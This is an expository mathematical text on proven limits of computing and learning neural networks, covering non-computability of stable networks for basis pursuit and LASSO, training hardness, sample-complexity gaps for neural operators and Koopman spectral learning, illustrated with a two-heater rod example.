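Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022) that, for some problems, a suitable network exists for every input but no algorithm can compute it from approximate data, regardless of the training method, computing time or amount of data.

### Two heaters and one thermometer

A problem with two unknowns shows how this can happen. A rod of length 1 has its ends in ice and a thermometer at its middle. One heater sits at $\tfrac14$ and another at or very close to $\tfrac34$. If the heaters run at powers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the steady reading, in suitable units, is $x_1+a\,x_2$. The factor $a$ is 1 if the second heater is exactly at $\tfrac34$, slightly above 1 if it is slightly nearer the middle, and slightly below 1 if it is slightly further away.

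The thermometer reads 1, and an engineer looks for the explanation that uses the least total power (a negative power means cooling):

$$\min\ |x_1|+|x_2|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+a\,x_2=1.$$

If one heater is more effective, the minimiser uses only that heater. It is $(1,0)$ for $a<1$ and $(0,1/a)$ for $a>1$. When $a=1$ the heaters are equally effective, and every point on the segment between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is a minimiser.

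By the finite-information argument, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If every reading of $a$ that an algorithm takes is 1, the readings also fit values very slightly below or above 1. The correct answer is $(1,0)$ for the values below and almost exactly $(0,1)$ for the values above. These answers are about $\sqrt2$ apart, so any point the algorithm returns is at least about 0.71 from one of them. A program that ignores $a$ and always returns $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ has an error of at most $1/\sqrt2$.

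### Generalised hardness of approximation

This is a case of generalised hardness of approximation, in which algorithms can solve a problem to any error above a threshold but none can reach an error below it. The name comes from hardness of approximation in computer science, where polynomial-time algorithms for some NP-hard problems can reach a certain error but no smaller one, assuming P ≠ NP. The limit in the heater problem does not depend on that assumption, and it remains however long the algorithm runs.

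The threshold can lie anywhere. If the thermometer reads $r$ instead of 1, the threshold is about $0.71r$. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, state the general result for basis pursuit, which is the problem

$$\min\ \|x\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax=y,$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. People use it to find solutions with few non-zero entries. Take any whole number $K$, at least two unknowns, and no more equations than unknowns. There is then a class of computable inputs on which some algorithm achieves every error above $10^{-K}$ and no algorithm achieves any error below it.

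LASSO, a standard tool in statistics, replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises $\|Ax-y\|^2+\lambda\|x\|_1$. Its minimiser also jumps. With $\lambda=0.1$ in the heater problem, it moves from $(0.95,0)$ to about $(0,0.95)$ as $a$ passes 1, so the threshold is about 0.67.

Bastounis and colleagues proved a finer result for basis pursuit, LASSO and linear programming. An answer has $K$ correct digits if its error is at most $10^{-K}$. For every $K>2$, they construct a class of inputs on which no algorithm can always obtain $K$ correct digits. One algorithm always obtains $K-1$ digits on this class, but its running time has no upper bound across the class. Another obtains $K-2$ digits in time polynomial in the number of unknowns.

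Two rods are enough to produce all three levels. Suppose rod A's thermometer reads 0.002 and its $a$ may equal 1, while rod B's thermometer reads 0.02 and its $a$ may be as close to 1 as we like but never equal to it. Three digits are impossible because the threshold for rod A is 0.0014. For two digits, the algorithm can return the midpoint for rod A, but it must find out which heater is better on rod B. It can do this by reading $a$ precisely enough to distinguish it from 1, which always succeeds but can take arbitrarily long. For one digit, the midpoints are accurate enough for both rods.

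Random choices do not remove the limit. An algorithm that tosses a coin and returns either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1/a)$ is right with probability at least $\tfrac12$, and no algorithm that always stops can do better. Suppose again that every reading of $a$ is 1. No answer lies within 0.7 of both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so there is at least one of these points that the algorithm lands near with probability at most $\tfrac12$. A value of $a$ just below or just above 1 makes that point, or one very close to it, the only correct answer.

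A randomised algorithm that is allowed to run forever can succeed with probability $\tfrac23$. It chooses with equal probability between returning $(1,0)$, returning $(0,1/a)$, and reading $a$ to increasing precision until it can tell that $a\neq1$, then giving the right answer. If $a\neq1$, two of the three choices succeed. If $a=1$, both immediate answers are correct and the third choice never stops. Bastounis and colleagues prove that $\tfrac23$ is the best possible probability for their classes too.

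### The theorem for neural networks

Now suppose the thermometer reading $y$ varies and we want a network that computes the two powers from it. For each $a$, a linear network does this exactly, returning $(y,0)$ if $a\le1$ and $(0,y/a)$ if $a>1$. The network is also stable, since a change in the reading changes the output by at most the same amount. But no algorithm given only approximate values of $a$ can always decide which of the two networks to build.

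Colbrook and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for a much larger setting, recovering an unknown vector $x\in\mathbb C^N$ from $m<N$ noisy measurements $y=Ax+e$, as when a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. They consider networks that solve basis pursuit with a noise tolerance, LASSO, or a variant called square-root LASSO.

The training data describe a matrix $A$ and finitely many sample measurements $y_1,\dots,y_R$. For each whole number $n$, the algorithm can request approximations of $A$ and $y_k$ within $2^{-n}$ of the true values. It also receives a solved example, a vector within $2^{-n}$ of a minimiser for those approximations.

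For every such $A$ and set of samples, there is a network that returns an exact minimiser for each sample. But for any whole numbers $K>2$ and $L$, there is a class of matrices and samples with these properties:

- No algorithm can always produce a network with $K$ correct digits on even one of the samples. No randomised algorithm can do so with probability above $\tfrac12$, which covers training by stochastic gradient descent.
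- Some algorithm always produces a network with $K-1$ correct digits, but no fixed amount of training data is enough for the whole class.
- Some algorithm produces a network with $K-2$ correct digits from only $L$ training data, and $L$ can be 1.

Since each set of samples is finite, needing more training data here means needing finer versions of the same samples.

The solved examples do not help, because they solve the approximate problem. Suppose the true $a$ is $1+10^{-9}$ and the algorithm has received the value 1. The point $(1,0)$ is then a valid solved example, although the true minimiser is close to $(0,1)$. If the examples were approximations to the true minimiser, an algorithm could copy them. Assuming that they solve only the approximate problem is reasonable when whoever prepares them knows $A$ only as precisely as the training algorithm does, but this does not hold for every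 data set.

Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem on square-root LASSO problems with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. They used LISTA networks, whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative method with trained weights, and their own FIRENETs, whose layers carry out a restarted optimisation method. They chose input classes for which the theorem rules out $K$ correct digits.

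| $K$ | Error needed for $K$ digits | Error of LISTA | Error of FIRENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00300 | 0.00260 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Every network was accurate to $K-1$ digits, but none to $K$. Improving the precision of the data from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-30}$ barely changed the errors. Because the input classes came from the proof, the experiment shows what the theorem predicts but not how often ordinary problems behave this way.

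### When an algorithm can compute the network

In the heater problem, the two competing answers $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are far apart, but their thermometer readings, 1 and $a$, are almost the same. Colbrook and colleagues prove that the difficulty disappears if the measurements separate all the plausible answers, in the sense that

$$\|x-x'\|\le C\,\|A(x-x')\|$$

for all vectors $x$ and $x'$ with few non-zero entries, arranged in a pattern that suits natural images. They assume a somewhat stronger condition, called the robust null space property, which implies this inequality. An algorithm that knows its constants can then build a FIRENET with a number of layers proportional to $n$. Its error is at most a constant times $\delta+e^{-n}$, where $\delta$ measures the noise and how far $x$ departs from the assumed pattern.

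For the heaters, the inequality requires $\sqrt2\le C\,|1-a|$, which no fixed $C$ satisfies for all $a$ near 1. Adding a second thermometer at $\tfrac14$ fixes this. One unit of power from the nearby heater raises its reading by 1.5, and one unit from the far heater raises it by about 0.5, so the two thermometers' readings determine both powers. For MRI, Colbrook and colleagues prove that suitably chosen random measurements have the required property with high probability.

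They also tested stability on MRI images. AUTOMAP, an image-reconstruction network that others had trained on brain scans, produced badly distorted images after tiny changes to its input. A FIRENET remained accurate under changes at least as large, and passing AUTOMAP's output through 25 FIRENET layers corrected the distortion. Another network, trained with noise added to its measurements, was stable but erased a small piece of text the researchers had inserted into the image.

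Training on worst-case disturbances can cause a similar loss of detail. If two training images give identical measurements, the network that minimises the usual loss for this training returns their average. For two equally effective heaters, that average is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is stable but wrong for both examples.

### Gradient descent near a tie

Wind and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network in the same setting. This network represents each entry of $x$ as $\theta_+^p-\theta_-^p$, with two positive parameters per entry and a fixed power $p\ge2$. They used gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, on the loss $\tfrac12\|Ax-y\|^2$. All the parameters start at the same small value $\alpha$.

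Researchers already knew that the result has almost the smallest possible $\|x\|_1$ when $\alpha$ is tiny. Wind and colleagues proved that it also approaches a particular minimiser of basis pursuit, with an error of at most

$$C_1\|y\|\left(\frac{\alpha^p}{\|y\|}\right)^{C_2},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the matrix $A$. No choice of constants works for every matrix. If one did, a user could choose $\alpha$ in advance and solve basis pursuit to any accuracy, which the threshold theorem rules out.

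In the heater problem, the error can shrink very slowly as $\alpha$ decreases. For $p=2$, gradient flow ends at $x_1=2\alpha^2\sinh s$ and $x_2=2\alpha^2\sinh(as)$, with $s$ chosen so that $x_1+ax_2=1$. For $a=1.01$, the true minimiser is about $(0,0.99)$, but training with $\alpha=10^{-10}$ ends at about $(0.39,0.61)$. Reducing $x_1$ to 0.01 requires $\alpha$ to be about $10^{-100}$, far below the smallest positive number that single precision can store. The training loss ends at zero in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the error.

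### Solvers that exist but cannot be learned

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a digital computer can fail. In a Type 1 failure, the problem has no computable solver. Exact classification is an example when two classes touch, because the answer jumps at the boundary, as the step function does. In a Type 2 failure, a computable solver exists, but no algorithm can learn it from data.

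They prove a Type 2 failure for neural networks in general. Fix an architecture with at least one hidden layer and at least three units in the first, a number of samples $n$ and a distance $\varepsilon$. For any learning algorithm, there is a network with computable weights that the algorithm cannot recover from any $n$ of its values. The algorithm always returns weights more than $\varepsilon$ away from every set that represents the same function.

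Steep functions explain why. Three ReLU units can make a narrow tent-shaped function with height 1 and any slope. If an algorithm works from approximate data, its output depends continuously on that data. So if the sample points come from a closed, bounded region and the values lie between 0 and 1, the weights it produces stay below some fixed limit. A steep enough tent needs weights far above that limit.

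This failure disappears if the user accepts a small error on the samples. For every $\varepsilon$ and $n$, some algorithm always finds a network within $\varepsilon$ of every sample value by trying all networks with rational weights, one after another, until one fits. This network may be completely wrong between the samples, where it can miss a narrow tent. If the user knows a bound on the true network's weights, the true network's slope is also bounded, and the algorithm can compute a distance around each sample within which the error stays below $\varepsilon$.

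So the heater problem has a stricter limit, because an error of 0.7 in its answer is unavoidable, whereas here only exact recovery is impossible.

### Rounding and exact hardware

Real computers store rounded numbers, and Boche and colleagues show that rounding removes many of these failures. If all the weights and data are whole numbers, an algorithm can find a network that matches every training sample exactly. If a classification problem has only finitely many possible inputs, a program can store the answer to each.

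However, the rounded problem may have a different answer from the original. Suppose a computer stores $a$ to three decimal places. The values 0.9996 and 1.0004 both become 1.000, and the computer can correctly return $(1,0)$ as a minimiser of the rounded problem. For the original problem with $a=1.0004$, this answer is wrong by 1.41. Boche and colleagues prove that when the original problem is uncomputable, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the rounded answer is close to the true one.

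A machine that received $a$ exactly and could test whether $a<1$ would solve the heater problem at once. *Inverse Problems Are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (2022) studies such idealised machines. Its method for basis pursuit replaces $\|x\|_1$ with a polynomial that stays close to it on a bounded region, then minimises the polynomial. The polynomial's minimiser can still be far from the original one, and the paper gives no worst-case bound on the distance. Exact arithmetic alone is also not enough, because the theorem of Colbrook and colleagues covers machines that compute exactly but receive approximate data.

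### Training can also be too expensive

Even with exact data, training can take too long. Around 1990, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training a network with only three units is NP-complete. Each of its two hidden units checks whether a point lies on the correct side of a plane, and the output is 1 if the point passes both checks.

Their proof starts from a colouring problem. Given a list of elements and some groups of three, we must colour each element red or blue so that no group has only one colour. To turn this into a training problem, we give each element its own coordinate axis and ask for these outputs:

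- 1 at the origin;
- 0 at the point one unit along each axis;
- 1 at the sum of the three points in each group.

If a network fits these data, each element's point fails at least one check. We colour the element red if it fails the first check and blue otherwise. If all three points in a group failed the same check, their sum would fail it too, because the origin passes. So no group has only one colour. Conversely, every valid colouring gives two planes that fit the data. Deciding whether the network can fit the data is therefore as hard as the colouring problem, which is NP-complete.

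Training ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs is probably even harder. If the weights can be any real numbers, deciding whether the error can fall below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Mathematicians expect that problem to lie outside NP. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the training problem is in NP, because a computer can check proposed weights quickly.

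These results concern networks that are only just large enough. Wind and colleagues note that modern networks usually have far more parameters than training points and can typically fit even random labels. But PINNs do not always have more parameters than points. The network that Raissi and colleagues trained on Burgers' equation had about three times as many points to match as parameters.

### How common are the hard inputs?

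The heater problem is hard only when $a$ is very close to 1. If the user knows that $a$ differs from 1 by at least 0.001, four decimal places are enough to choose the right heater. This distance from the jump measures the difficulty, and standard condition numbers can miss it. The matrix in the heater problem is the single row $(1,a)$, whose condition number is 1. In the classes of Bastounis and colleagues, the matrices have condition numbers of at most 3.2, and two other standard measures stay below 4 and 179. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) uses a condition-based analysis of this kind to study which variables LASSO selects when the input is approximate.

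To answer the objection that their inputs are exotic, Bastounis and colleagues tested widely used software. They gave MATLAB's linear programming solver the heater problem with $a=1-\delta$ and no negative powers. For $\delta=2^{-24}$, about $6\times10^{-8}$, the default method was exact. For $\delta=2^{-26}$, it returned an answer that was off by 1.4 and reported success. But double precision stores such values of $a$ with many more digits than needed, so the solver's stopping tolerance is a more likely cause than any limit on computation.

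Their LASSO test fits the theory better. With default settings, MATLAB's routine had an error of 1.17 at $\delta=2^{-15}$. With a tighter tolerance and a much higher iteration limit, it found the correct answer in 23 minutes. At $\delta=2^{-20}$, it had produced no answer after 12 hours.

They also tested random inputs, using one equation, a growing number of unknowns and 1,200 trials for each size. When the coefficients are drawn uniformly from an interval, they report, the chance that SPGL1, a popular basis pursuit solver, gets even one digit right tends to zero as the number of unknowns grows. This happens because the largest coefficients become nearly equal. With 1,000 coefficients between 0 and 1, the largest two differ by only about 0.001 on average.

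They present these tests as evidence that non-computability is not rare, but the tests show only that general-purpose solvers often fail near ties, not that every algorithm fails on typical inputs. With one equation, basis pursuit puts all the weight on the largest coefficient, and a program can find the largest of 1,000 stored numbers immediately.

In many applications the threshold is also harmless. Suppose the matrix satisfies the robust null space property and basis pursuit allows a misfit $\|Ax-y\|\le\delta$ to account for measurement noise. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the threshold then lies between $\delta/2$ and a constant times $\delta$. With 1 per cent noise, no algorithm can always find the minimiser to within 0.5 per cent, but the noise already limits how closely the minimiser matches the true signal. They use this to explain why basis pursuit works well in practice.

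In a University of Cambridge article on the neural network theorem, Antun said that "you can never get the perfect information" to build the required network, however accurate the data. That is true for the classes of problems in the theorem, but not for the MRI problems for which the same research gives an algorithm.

### Does any theorem cover the PINN loss?

These theorems concern inverse problems, optimisation problems with a matrix as input, classification, and fitting a network to sample values. None covers the PINN loss, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have proved that minimising it has a threshold of this kind.

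Haugen and colleagues argue that the theorems still matter for PDEs, because basic convex problems such as LASSO already have thresholds and the non-convex problems of training networks will have them too. They conclude that an error bound for the best network does not guarantee the accuracy of the network that training produces. The conclusion is right, but it does not depend on undecidability, since training can also miss the best network by ending in a poor local minimum.

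Two results apply to settings closer to ordinary training. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) presents networks that approximately minimise standard cost functions but that no randomised algorithm can compute with probability better than $\tfrac12$. Boche and colleagues cite a proof that, even for simple networks, no algorithm reaches a near-optimal training loss on every data set.

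For example, suppose a data set has the value 0 at position 0 and the value 1 at position $h$. If $h$ is tiny but not zero, a steep enough network fits both points with zero loss. If $h=0$, the best possible mean-square loss is $\tfrac14$. An algorithm that reads $h$ only approximately cannot distinguish the two cases. A PINN avoids this particular problem because the user chooses the sample points and knows them exactly.

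For some equations, such as the heat equation, a small loss is also all that a user needs. Any network with a sufficiently small residual is accurate enough, even if it is not close to the best network. In the heater problem with $a=1.000001$, however, the point $(1,0)$ has an error of 1.41 even though its objective value is only a millionth above the minimum.

An accurate network for the heat equation is computable, at least if the solution is smooth and the user knows enough about the initial temperature. An algorithm can list all $\tanh$ networks with rational weights in order of size and compute increasingly tight upper bounds on each network's residual. Haugen and colleagues provide such bounds, and the approximation theorems guarantee that some network on the list has a residual below any chosen level. The search therefore always ends with a network whose error is provably below $\varepsilon$.

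The search is useless in practice, because trying only ten values for each weight of a network with 3,000 weights would take $10^{3000}$ evaluations. Gradient descent is far faster but has no such guarantee.

The threshold does apply to some tasks that involve PDEs, such as the heater problem, where the number $a$ comes from solving the steady heat equation. The temperature that given heaters produce is easy to compute to any accuracy, but finding the least total power from one thermometer reading is not. A PINN that learns the unknown heater powers along with the temperature has the same limit as every other algorithm.

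## How many solved examples does learning need?

Even if training always found the best network that the data allow, a neural operator would still need enough solved examples, and each example requires running a conventional solver. If a run takes one minute, 10,000 examples take about a week and 10 million take 19 years. Whether an accurate operator is practical depends on how quickly its error falls as the number of examples grows.

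The approximation theorems count parameters, so they do not determine how many solved examples learning needs. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, compare the number of parameters an accurate network needs with the number of samples any method needs to find one. Researchers call the difference the theory-to-practice gap.

### Rates in parameters and in samples

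A function on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions belongs to the class $U^\alpha$ if, for every positive whole number $n$, some ReLU network with at most $n$ non-zero weights is within $n^{-\alpha}$ of it at every point. The weights must lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the networks may have at most $L$ layers. When $\alpha$ is large, even small networks can approximate the function very accurately. With $\alpha=10$, a tenfold smaller error takes only about 1.26 times as many weights.

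A learning method is given only the function's exact values at $N$ points. It may choose the points at random and process the values in any way, with unlimited computing time. Its error is the largest $L^p$ error over all functions in the class, averaged over any random choices the method makes. For finite $p$, the $L^p$ norm is the $p$th root of the average $p$th power of the function's absolute value, so $p=2$ gives the root mean square. For $p=\infty$ it is the maximum norm. The method has rate $\beta$ if its error is at most a constant times $N^{-\beta}$ for every $N$.

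Simple counting suggests that $\beta$ could equal $\alpha$, since finding $n$ weights should take about $n$ samples. This is correct for polynomials. For ReLU networks with $L\ge3$, Grohs and colleagues prove that every method satisfies

$$\beta\le\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor L/2\rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ is $L/2$ rounded down. The last fraction is always below 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed $1/p+1/d$, however large $\alpha$ is.

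For $\alpha=10$ and $L=4$, the table gives the factor by which the number of samples must grow to make the error ten times smaller, at the best rate the bound allows.

| Dimension $d$ | $L^2$ error | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 52 | $10^{12}$ |
| 100 | 93 | $10^{120}$ |

In high dimensions the $L^2$ factor approaches 100, the same as for Monte Carlo integration. If the networks may have any number of layers, the second term of the bound vanishes and $\beta$ cannot exceed $1/p$. The true rate could be slower than the bound, and it is an open problem whether the bound can be lowered to $1/p$ for networks of limited depth.

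### A spike between the samples

The proof places a narrow spike where the method has taken no samples. With 1,000 sample points in three dimensions, cubes of side 0.05 centred on the points fill at most $1000\times0.05^3=12.5$ per cent of the unit cube. A spike of width 0.05 centred at a random point therefore misses every sample with probability at least 87.5 per cent.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the spike points up or down. A method whose samples are all zero gives the same answer in both cases, so its error in one of them is at least the norm of the spike. A box-shaped spike of height 1 has an $L^2$ norm of about 0.011 and a maximum norm of 1. In general, $N$ samples can all miss a spike with volume proportional to $1/N$, whose $L^p$ norm is proportional to $N^{-1/p}$. This gives the first term of the bound.

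The second term arises because the spike must belong to $U^\alpha$, which forces its height to shrink as it narrows. With weights of at most 1, a layer can steepen a slope only by adding up many copies of a unit. These gains multiply across layers, so deeper networks allow taller spikes, which makes the bound stricter.

Samples of the function's derivatives don't help, because they are also zero away from the spike. An average over the whole cube would reveal that a spike exists. Grohs and colleagues expect the limits to hold in general when a method can use such non-local data, but they leave the question open.

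The proof also relies on the fact that multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Fourier neural operators usually use smooth activation functions, for which nobody has proved a gap of this kind.

### From functions to operators

For a neural operator, each sample is a solved example, made up of an input function and its solution. Because the inputs have infinitely many dimensions, the bound applies for every $d$ at once, and the term with $1/d$ disappears. Grohs and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a rate above $1/p$, even if very small neural operators approximate the target extremely well. The result covers DeepONets and a simple design that is a special case of Fourier neural operators.

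Here the error is averaged over random inputs that vary in infinitely many independent directions, such as sums of sine waves in which the strength of the $j$th wave has standard deviation $1/j$. The theorem concerns operators that return a single number, such as the temperature at one point. Learning an operator that returns a whole function is at least as hard.

For the $L^2$ error, a tenfold improvement therefore takes at least 100 times as many examples. If 1,000 examples give an error of 10 per cent, reaching 1 per cent takes at least 100,000. If the method must keep the largest error small over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs, the best rate is zero, so no method can guarantee that its error falls like any power of $N$, not even $N^{-0.01}$.

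The hard operators are also spikes. For the rod, one could return zero for every starting temperature except those whose first ten wave strengths fall in one small box. The heat equation does not behave like this. The theorem limits what a user can guarantee when they know only that small networks approximate the operator well. Knowing more about the equation may allow faster learning.

Knowing only that a problem is well-posed does not guarantee that its solution operator can be learned from few examples. A Lipschitz operator magnifies a change in the data by at most a fixed factor, but the number of examples needed to learn a general Lipschitz operator still grows exponentially with the accuracy required. Fewer examples are enough for operators that Fourier neural operators approximate efficiently. Grohs and colleagues cite a proof that if the $L^2$ error of the approximation falls as a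 power of the number of parameters, some method achieves an error that falls as a power of the number of examples, though usually a smaller power.

### Operators that depend smoothly on their input

Reinhardt, Wang and Zech (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Neural Operators*, prove learning rates for a nonlinear operator from a real PDE. Their example is Darcy flow, which describes water seeping through rock:

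$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=f.$$

Here $a$ is the conductivity of the rock, $u$ is the pressure and $f$ describes fixed sources and sinks. The equation holds in a $d$-dimensional box with periodic boundary conditions. The operator maps $a$ to $u$, and the learning method is trained on $n$ random conductivities with a noisy solution for each.

Every conductivity must stay above a fixed positive value, and a known constant must bound its Sobolev norm with $s$ derivatives. The network turns $a$ into a list of coefficients, processes them, and builds $u$ from the result. If the size of the network grows suitably with $n$, the mean-square error of the best fit to the data is at most about

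$$n^{-(2s+2-3d)/(2s+2-d)},$$

up to a constant and an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For $d=2$ and $s=6$, the exponent is $-\tfrac23$. The root-mean-square error then falls like $n^{-1/3}$, and a tenfold improvement takes about 1,000 times as many examples. For $s=20$ it takes about 170 times as many, and the factor approaches 100 as $s$ grows.

The proof relies on $u$ depending analytically on $a$. If the conductivity is the same everywhere, doubling it halves the pressure, so $u=u_1/a$, where $u_1$ is the solution for $a=1$. The function $1/a$ has a convergent power series around every positive $a$, and the lower limit on the conductivity keeps $a$ away from zero, where the series fails. An analytic operator cannot contain a hidden spike, just as an analytic function cannot contain the bumps that make integration hard. The smoothness of $a$ also helps, because it weakens the fine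 waves in $a$ and leaves fewer coefficients that matter.

The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the smallest squared misfit, so the difficulties described in the previous section remain. Reinhardt and colleagues note that no matching lower bounds are known for infinite-dimensional inputs, so faster rates may be possible.

### When one example is enough

Linear equations can need far fewer examples. Suppose a rod of length 1 has its ends in ice and an unknown conductivity $a(x)$. Its steady temperature obeys $-(a u')'=f$. We heat the rod uniformly, so that $f=1$, and record the temperature $u$. Integrating the equation gives

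$$a(x)\,u'(x)=c-x$$

for some constant $c$. At the hottest point $u'=0$, so $c$ is the position of that point. The formula $a(x)=(c-x)/u'(x)$ then gives the conductivity everywhere else. A single solved example has determined the whole solution operator, because once we know $a$ we can compute the temperature for any other heat source. The readings must be very accurate, since the formula involves the slope of $u$.

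This shortcut is not available in three dimensions, but heat from a distant source still arrives smoothed out, so a few numbers describe the effect of one region on another far away. Boullé, Halikias and Townsend used this in 2023 to prove that a randomised algorithm can learn the solution operators of linear elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as this one. Its error falls faster than any inverse power of the number of examples. This is consistent with the theory-to-practice gap because the algorithm exploits the linearity and smoothing of the equation. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* lists the extension to nonlinear equations as an open problem.

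### Learning a system from its trajectories

Sometimes nobody knows the equation, and the only data are recordings of a system. Suppose the state $x$ follows an unknown rule $x_{n+1}=F(x_n)$, and we have snapshots, which are pairs of consecutive states. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko study what an algorithm can learn about the system's long-term behaviour from these snapshots.

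The Koopman operator $\mathcal K$ takes any measurement $g$ of the state and returns its value one step later, so $(\mathcal Kg)(x)=g(F(x))$. This operator is linear even when $F$ is not. Its spectrum consists, roughly, of the numbers $\lambda$ for which some measurement is almost exactly multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. If we record the heated rod every 0.1 time units, the strength of $\sin x$ is multiplied by 0.905 at each step and the strength of $\sin2x$ by 0.670, so both numbers are in the spectrum. Complex numbers in the spectrum describe oscillations. For example, a yearly cycle in monthly data gives $\lambda=e^{i\pi/6}$, whose twelfth power is 1.

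The usual method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), uses a chosen list of measurements to fit a matrix to the snapshots, then computes the matrix's eigenvalues. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) explains that these eigenvalues need not converge to the spectrum, because no sequence of finite matrices approximates a typical Koopman operator uniformly well.

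The rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part shows what can go wrong. It turns the wave $e^{2\pi ikx}$ into $e^{2\pi i(2k)x}$. If our list contains the waves with $k$ between $-m$ and $m$, repeated doubling moves every wave except the constant off the list, so the matrix has only the eigenvalues 0 and 1, however large $m$ is. But the true spectrum, in the sense above, is the whole circle $|\lambda|=1$.

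The false eigenvalue is easy to detect by testing its measurement $\varphi$. The root-mean-square of $\varphi(F(x))-\lambda\varphi(x)$ over the snapshots estimates how far $\varphi$ is from being multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. For $\lambda=0$ in the doubling example, this error is 1 for every $\varphi$ of norm 1. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko build their algorithms on this test.

### Systems that defeat every algorithm

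Even so, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko prove that, for some classes of systems, no sequence of algorithms converges to the spectrum for every system in the class. One such class consists of the continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps of a disc. Another consists of the smooth, invertible maps of the interval from 0 to 1 with a common bound on their derivatives. The result holds even if the algorithms can measure $F$ at any number of points and to any accuracy. No randomised method can converge with probability above 50 per cent for every system in either class.

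The proof relies on the fact that a spectrum can change suddenly. If a disc turns by exactly a third of a circle at each step, every measurement repeats after three steps, and the spectrum contains only the three cube roots of 1. If the turn is larger by a tiny irrational fraction of a circle, the spectrum is the whole circle $|\lambda|=1$, which includes the point $-1$, at distance 1 from the nearest cube root.

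An adversary can use such changes to mislead any given sequence of algorithms:

1. Start with a system and wait until an algorithm in the sequence returns an answer close to its spectrum. By then it has measured $F$ at only finitely many points.
2. Deform the system so that those measurements stay the same but the spectrum is very different.
3. Wait until a later algorithm returns an answer close to the new spectrum, then deform the system again to change the spectrum back.
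4. Repeat on smaller and smaller discs, so that the deformed systems converge to a single limit.

On the limiting system, the algorithm's answers switch between two different spectra forever. This construction repeats a finite-information argument infinitely often, so the algorithm fails even if it only has to be right in the limit.

Knowing that the system preserves a volume, as a frictionless mechanical system does, makes the problem easier. So does knowing a modulus of continuity, which limits how far apart $F(x)$ and $F(y)$ can be when $x$ and $y$ are close. The table shows how many successive limits an algorithm needs to find the spectrum of every continuous system in each class.

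| What the user knows about the system | Limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, with a known modulus of continuity | 1 |
| It has a known modulus of continuity | 2 |
| It preserves volume | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

When the user knows neither a modulus of continuity nor whether the system preserves volume, the three limits are the number of snapshots, the number of measurements in the list, and a tolerance for the test. Without a known modulus of continuity, no rule for choosing the number of measurements from the number of snapshots works for every system, because time averages can converge arbitrarily slowly. If the system may not preserve volume, it is hard to tell temporary from permanent behaviour. In the easiest class, one algorithm converges and bounds the error of every number it returns.

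Some questions remain hard in that class. For smooth, invertible, volume-preserving maps of a torus, deciding whether the Koopman operator has an exact eigenvalue other than 1 takes two successive limits. Methods that compress a system into a few variables with linear dynamics look for such eigenvalues, so they cannot in general confirm that they have found one. An approximate eigenvalue is easier to verify and is still useful for forecasting. If the verified error is 0.001 per step, the forecast of the corresponding measurement is off by at most about 0.1 after 100 steps, in the $L^2$ norm.

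The test also works on real data. On monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, it identified 17 reliable eigenvalues among many false ones. Forecasts based on tested eigenvalues were more accurate than IceNet, a deep learning model, at every lead time from two to six months. They used at most 260,100 parameters, compared with IceNet's 44 million, and training took less than a second on a laptop.

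These results use the $L^2$ norm, and the number of limits an algorithm needs can change with the norm. *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie, 2025) uses spaces in which a small norm guarantees small values at every point. Its algorithms don't need the limit of infinitely many snapshots, and they give error bounds for predictions at individual states. The paper also proves that no randomised algorithm using fewer limits can succeed with probability above $\tfrac23$.

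### What an average error promises for a new input

The $L^2$ error of a neural operator is a root-mean-square average over a distribution of inputs. If it is 0.01 over the training distribution, then by Chebyshev's inequality the error exceeds 0.1 on at most 1 per cent of new inputs from that distribution. The average does not bound the error on any single input. A learner that misses the spike in the three-dimensional example has an $L^2$ error of 0.011 but is wrong by 1 at the spike.

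Users usually estimate a network's average error by testing it on solved examples kept out of training. If none of 1,000 such examples has an error above 0.1, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error exceeds 0.1 on fewer than 0.3 per cent of inputs from the distribution that the examples came from.

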